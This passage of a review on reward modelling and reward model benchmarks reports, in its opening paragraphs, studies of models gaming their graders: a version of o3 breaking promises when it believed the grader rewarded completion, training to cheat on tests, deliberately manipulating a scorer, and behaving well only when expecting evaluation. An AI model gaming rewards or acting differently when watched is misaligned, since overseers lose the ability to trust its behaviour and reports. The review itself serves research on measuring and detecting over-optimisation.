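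A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. In another model, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. These results come from coding and alignment tasks, so they don't show how common reward-seeking is in summarisation, translation or ordinary chat.

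A model that seeks reward could deliberately manipulate its scorer, a failure called adversarial Goodhart. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their scaling laws might fail once models could. A model that can recognise tests may also behave well only when it expects to be graded.

### Signs that a run has passed its peak

The training score is almost useless for detecting when the panel's score peaks. In all four main runs of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the training score was highest at or just before the final checkpoint, including the two runs in which the panel's score had peaked midway.

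KL divergence is easy to track, but a developer can use it to limit optimisation only after finding the KL value at which output quality peaks for the same reward model and training method.

A second scorer is more informative, and the warning sign is that its score falls while the first rises. A widening gap between the two scores is not enough, since the noise model predicts a growing gap even while quality improves. As Yang and colleagues point out, a constant bias in either scorer can't make the scores move in opposite directions, although a bias that changes with the policy's style could. The second scorer also needs different training data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a larger reward model trained on the same preferences detected less overoptimisation than an LLM judge that was not trained on them.

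Growing disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble shows that the policy has reached text they can't score reliably. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' rankings of summaries diverged during training, most of all when the KL penalty was weak. But disagreement doesn't reveal errors the models share, such as scoring lists too highly. Counting known features such as lists, length and copied text catches those errors with little computation. Loss of variety is a broader symptom of over-optimisation. Yang and colleagues observed it late in training, when models trained without their remedy gave uniform, template-like answers.

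For rubric rewards, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a signal that needs no second judge. The researchers sample answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then calculate

gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − the same average with it

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being prompted to. When the gap stops narrowing, the policy has probably stopped improving. In all four runs, the gap's best point came within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. But the panel used the same rubrics, so this agreement doesn't show that the gap can be used to detect faults the rubrics omit.

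Blind human comparisons between checkpoints are the most direct check, but they are slow and fail if the policy has learned to exploit the raters' weaknesses.

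## Does a reward model that tests well produce better outputs?

Developers training a chatbot can choose among dozens of published reward models. The surest way to compare them is to train a policy with each one and ask people which policy produces the best outputs, but this is expensive. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, needed nine training runs and 12,190 human votes to compare nine reward models.

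A reward model benchmark is a cheaper substitute. It is an agreement test with a fixed set of prompts, each with two or more outputs whose order of quality is already known, either from human choices or because only one output is correct. The result is usually the reward model's accuracy, the share of prompts on which it scores the best output highest. The benchmark is only useful as a substitute if the reward models that do well on it also lead to better outputs.

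### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) presented the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. It had 2,985 prompts with two outputs each, covering ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the first and second versions of the benchmark agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own. They take this as a possible sign that other developers had tuned their models to the first version.

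About 70% of the nearly 1,900 prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unpublished questions that people typed to chatbots. Many other reward model benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests that developers later run on their policies. A reward model that had seen those prompts in training could score well on the benchmark and also appear to improve the policy, so a correlation between the two results would prove little.

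In five of its six tasks, the new version compares the correct output with three faulty ones instead of one. The sixth task, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it earns more credit if the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

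Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The format alone could explain much of the drop, because a scorer now has to get three comparisons right instead of one. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later split most of RewardBench 2 back into pairs, and the LLM judges it tested got 83% to 93% of them right.

### Human votes on nine trained policies

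Frick and colleagues built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations and checked whether it predicted people's opinions of trained policies. One part has 16,038 pairs of outputs from 20 language models, along with the choices 6,120 Chatbot Arena users made between them. The other has 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, and 32 outputs for each prompt.

To check this, the researchers used a small Llama model to generate 16 outputs for each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the output that each of the nine reward models scored highest with another of the 16. They then used direct preference optimisation to train nine copies of the Llama model, one on each reward model's pairs. Chatbot Arena users compared the copies over six days in September 2024, without knowing which was which.

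Five of the nine policies scored above the starting model and four scored slightly below it. The best had a rating of 1,216, against 1,178 for the starting model. On the Arena's usual scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, the best policy's 38-point lead corresponds to winning 55% of votes against the starting model. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy, at 1,172. The two best policies came from the Athene reward models, which Frick and several co-authors had helped to develop.

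Accuracy on individual human choices predicted these ratings better than any other measure, and the benchmark's correlation with them reached 0.77. How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models as whole systems barely predicted the ratings. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings across these nine reward models.

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average. Suppose one reward model is right 72% of the time in each of six categories, while another is right 80% of the time in five of them but only 50% in maths. The second has the higher average, 75%, but its scores give a policy no guidance on maths. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit any such weakness during training.

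However, the advantage of worst-case measures was small. Accuracy in the weaker categories correlated with the ratings at about 0.80. With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers had also tried 12 measures in 12 domains, and they word the finding cautiously.

The benchmark's human choices and the final votes also came from the same website. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, the human-choice measures predicted them slightly less well, which suggests that a shared taste for certain styles explained part of the agreement. The measures based on checkable answers predicted the adjusted ratings as well as before.

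### One benchmark, two uses

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, they sampled 16 outputs per prompt from the 8B Tulu 3 model and had each of 113 reward models choose one. The prompts came from seven tests, most with checkable answers in areas such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average result of its choices. Of the benchmark's tasks, factuality was the best single predictor of that result.

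The same model was trained by reinforcement learning with each of 17 reward models, and the resulting policies were measured on nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1. The weakest reward models produced worse policies than the others, but above a modest benchmark score, higher scores made little difference. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. These performed about as well as a model trained by direct preference optimisation on the same data, which averaged 60.3.

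Some of the reward models that scored best on the benchmark hardly improved the policy. They had been trained from a different starting model than the policy, such as a Llama chat model instead of a version of Tulu. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, rather than download the reward model itself.

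The levelling off may partly reflect how the team reported results. They trained each policy with several settings and kept the best intermediate checkpoint. If quality collapsed late in training with one reward model but not with another, this procedure would hide the difference.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

If a reward model's errors were pure noise, accuracy would say everything about how well it works. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, as in the simplest model of overoptimisation. The share of any gain in score that comes from quality is then

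share = sin²(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) calculated numerically that only about 10% of the gain is real at an accuracy of 60%, half at 75%, and about 90% at 90%. They then tested whether reward models follow this relationship.

They trained ten reward models on copies of the same data, each with a different share of the labels reversed. Each model served in turn as the true scorer while the other nine served as imperfect scorers, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured how much optimising a policy against the imperfect scorer raised its true score, as a fraction of the rise from optimising against the true scorer.

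Accuracy predicted this fraction, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But scorers with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies, and several pairings fell far from the predicted curve. Under heavy selection, the true score declined for nearly every scorer when one reward model served as the truth, but hardly declined when another did.

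A reward model that tests well may not produce better outputs, partly because accuracy counts all mistakes equally, while a policy produces some kinds of output more often than others. The most informative test pairs for best-of-n compared a middling output with a poor one, but for reinforcement learning, which changed the policy more, they compared a very good output with a middling one. A benchmark full of obviously bad outputs may therefore be a poor guide to how well a reward model will work in the later stages of training.

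Wen, Lou and colleagues also found that testing with five outputs per prompt instead of two slightly improved the predictions, which supports RewardBench 2's move away from pairs. But the benefit for reinforcement learning largely disappeared when they held the number of human comparisons constant.

### Why an accurate scorer can train a policy slowly

Reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. Razin and colleagues (2025) found that training makes little progress if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the outputs a policy tends to produce, even if it ranks them correctly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result.

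In a simplified policy with a separate weight for each output, training changes the logarithm of an output's weight at the rate

rate = probability of the output × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose a policy writes a good output half the time and a bad one the other half. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the outputs correctly, so best-of-n would pick the good output with either. But policy gradient training initially shifts the policy towards the good output at a rate proportional to that output's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. This product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with the first reward model and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 with the second, so learning starts 50 times more slowly with the second.

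A KL penalty makes the difference permanent. With a coefficient of 0.05, the optimal policy under the first reward model produces the good output almost always, but under the second it does so only 60% of the time. Multiplying the second model's scores by 50 would fix this. Rescaling would not help if a reward model's score gaps were large on some prompts and small on others, because the prompts with large gaps would still dominate training.

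Shang and colleagues also find, less intuitively, that some scoring errors speed up learning. A policy might write the best possible output (true reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 20% of the time and bad ones (−1) otherwise, for an average reward of −0.62. It learns each output at a rate equal to the output's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That rate is 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, for the best output and 0.20 × 1.42, or about 0.28, for the mediocre one. The policy therefore learns to write the mediocre output first, and once it writes that output almost every time, it has little left to learn from.

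If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 as well, the average falls to −0.98, and only the best output scores above it, so training moves directly towards the best output. This error helps training, but it lowers the reward model's accuracy. The researchers prove that the delay caused by the mediocre output can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a single prompt and outputs with nothing in common. If the mediocre output resembles the best one, learning to write it may do no harm.

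The team used this theory to design a more forgiving accuracy measure. It ignores a wrong ranking if the worse output still scores below the policy's average, because training is unlikely to favour that output. They then trained each of four small language models three times with each of 13 reward models, and used a separate reward model's scores as the ground truth. The new measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. The trends were similar when the team measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 and when a GPT model judged the policies.

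### Right choices for the wrong reasons

LLM judges often explain their choices, so researchers can check whether a correct choice had a good reason. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the judge compares a sympathetic reply with a clinical one. It correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but its stated reason is that the reply uses a bulleted list. A policy trained with this judge could learn to write lists.

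The researchers first compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train the same 8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on tests of reasoning, coding and general ability kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

Gemini 3 Pro then wrote a reference explanation for each benchmark pair and checked whether the judges' reasons matched it. On one benchmark, HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave a mismatched reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues' fidelity score, the share of all pairs in which both the choice and the reason are right, was 31% for RRM-32B and 45% for Qwen3-14B.

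The table shows how each measure correlated with the average test results of the policies that the judges trained.

| Benchmark | Choice correct | Choice and reason correct |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 0.22 | 0.96 |

The contrast is striking, but it comes from about seven judges, and RRM-32B accounts for much of it. The paper lists the test results of policies trained by six other judges. Among those six, the correlations work out at 0.65 to 0.81 for correct choices and 0.81 to 0.92 for correct choices with correct reasons. The fidelity score still has the higher correlation, but six judges are too few to establish the difference.

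Lai and colleagues provide more direct support with a training experiment. They trained two versions of an 8B judge, rewarding the first for correct choices and the second only when its reason was also correct. The two versions' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on all three benchmarks, but the policy trained with the second judge averaged 59.7 on the tests, compared with 57.6 for the policy trained with the first. With 14B judges, the averages were 61.7 and 59.4.

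The results depend heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which supplied the reference reasons and also checked the judges' reasons against them. Its decisions agreed well with people's in a sample of 53 cases. But there can be several good reasons to prefer one reply, and a judge loses credit if it gives a good reason that differs from Gemini's.

### Benchmarks for narrower qualities

A benchmark may predict results better if it tests the quality that the developer wants to improve. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests instruction following. It has 842 instructions with about seven outputs each, and people checked every output against a list of requirements. One output counts as better than another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more. Scorers have to rank the outputs because reinforcement learning uses more information than which output is best.

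When Gemini 3 Pro checked each requirement separately, its rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.61 with the correct order, compared with 0.76 for people. The specialised reward models, which scored each output as a whole, all stayed below 0.2. To test the benchmark's predictions, the researchers had 15 judges pick the best of eight outputs for 300 new instructions, and people checked how many requirements the selected outputs met. The benchmark predicted these results better than existing benchmarks did, though it probably helped that it used the same kind of checklist as the final test. The researchers did not train any policies.

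*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can predict which output suits a particular user. In each of its 2,830 pairs, both outputs are good answers in general, but only one meets criteria written for the person who asked. The best model scored about 76% in its strongest category.

In the main test, the scorers received no information about the user. They could do better than chance only because some personal criteria overlap with what most people want, so a high score doesn't show that a reward model can adapt to individuals. Adding the user's history to the prompt lowered accuracy, but first turning the history into a list of likely criteria helped.

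Ma and colleagues compared the benchmark with two earlier personalised test sets by using six reward models to guide a very small policy. A 32B language model judged the outputs against each user's criteria. The new benchmark's rank correlation with these judgments was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, while neither earlier set exceeded 0.14. It was also better at ranking the most useful reward models near the top. But with only six reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so none of these correlations is reliably different from zero. The team's narrow confidence intervals are for each reward model's accuracy over many pairs and don't reduce this uncertainty.

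### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the studies that related ordinary benchmark accuracy to later results.

| Study | Scorers | Use of the scores | Judge of the results | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-n | Seven tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Reinforcement learning | Nine tests | Levels off |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Direct preference optimisation | Human votes | 0.77 |
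| Wen, Lou and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Another reward model | 0.75 (rank) |
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | 10 | Reinforcement learning | Another reward model | 0.61 (rank) |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Another reward model | Below 0.4 (rank) |
| Lai and colleagues | About 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-n | LLM judge | 0.26 (rank) |
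| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Reinforcement learning | LLM judge | 0.37 (rank) |

Studies disagree partly because they use the scores differently. In best-of-n, the reward model picks the best of several existing outputs, which is much like the benchmark's task. The results of reinforcement learning also depend on how spread out the scores are, what the policy already tends to write and how the reward model handles new kinds of text. Both of the larger studies that tested the two uses found that accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues found the reverse, but they tested too few reward models for this to be strong evidence.

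The spread of accuracy among the scorers matters just as much. Malik and colleagues deliberately included weak and strong reward models, while the judges in the R-Align study all scored between 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3. If accuracy and results have a correlation of 0.87 across a wide range of reward models, the expected correlation falls to 0.40 among models whose accuracies are a quarter as spread out, provided everything else stays the same. A benchmark that separates bad reward models from good ones can therefore be of little use for choosing among the good ones, which is the choice most developers face.

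Small samples also make these results hard to compare. A correlation of 0.37 from seven judges has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.9, which includes the 0.77 that Frick and colleagues found. The kinds of error also differed. Wen, Lou and colleagues reversed labels at random, which mostly produces scattered mistakes, whereas RRM-32B seems to have made consistent errors that a policy could exploit.

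Only Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies. Shang and colleagues and Wen, Lou and colleagues used another reward model as the ground truth, which can hide errors that the models share. The tests with checkable answers avoid that problem but measure only correctness, not whether a reader would find the answer clear or useful.

None of these studies trained a system for summarisation or translation. The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who moved reward models between languages and found that accuracy on held-out ratings hardly predicted which reward model would lead to the best summaries.
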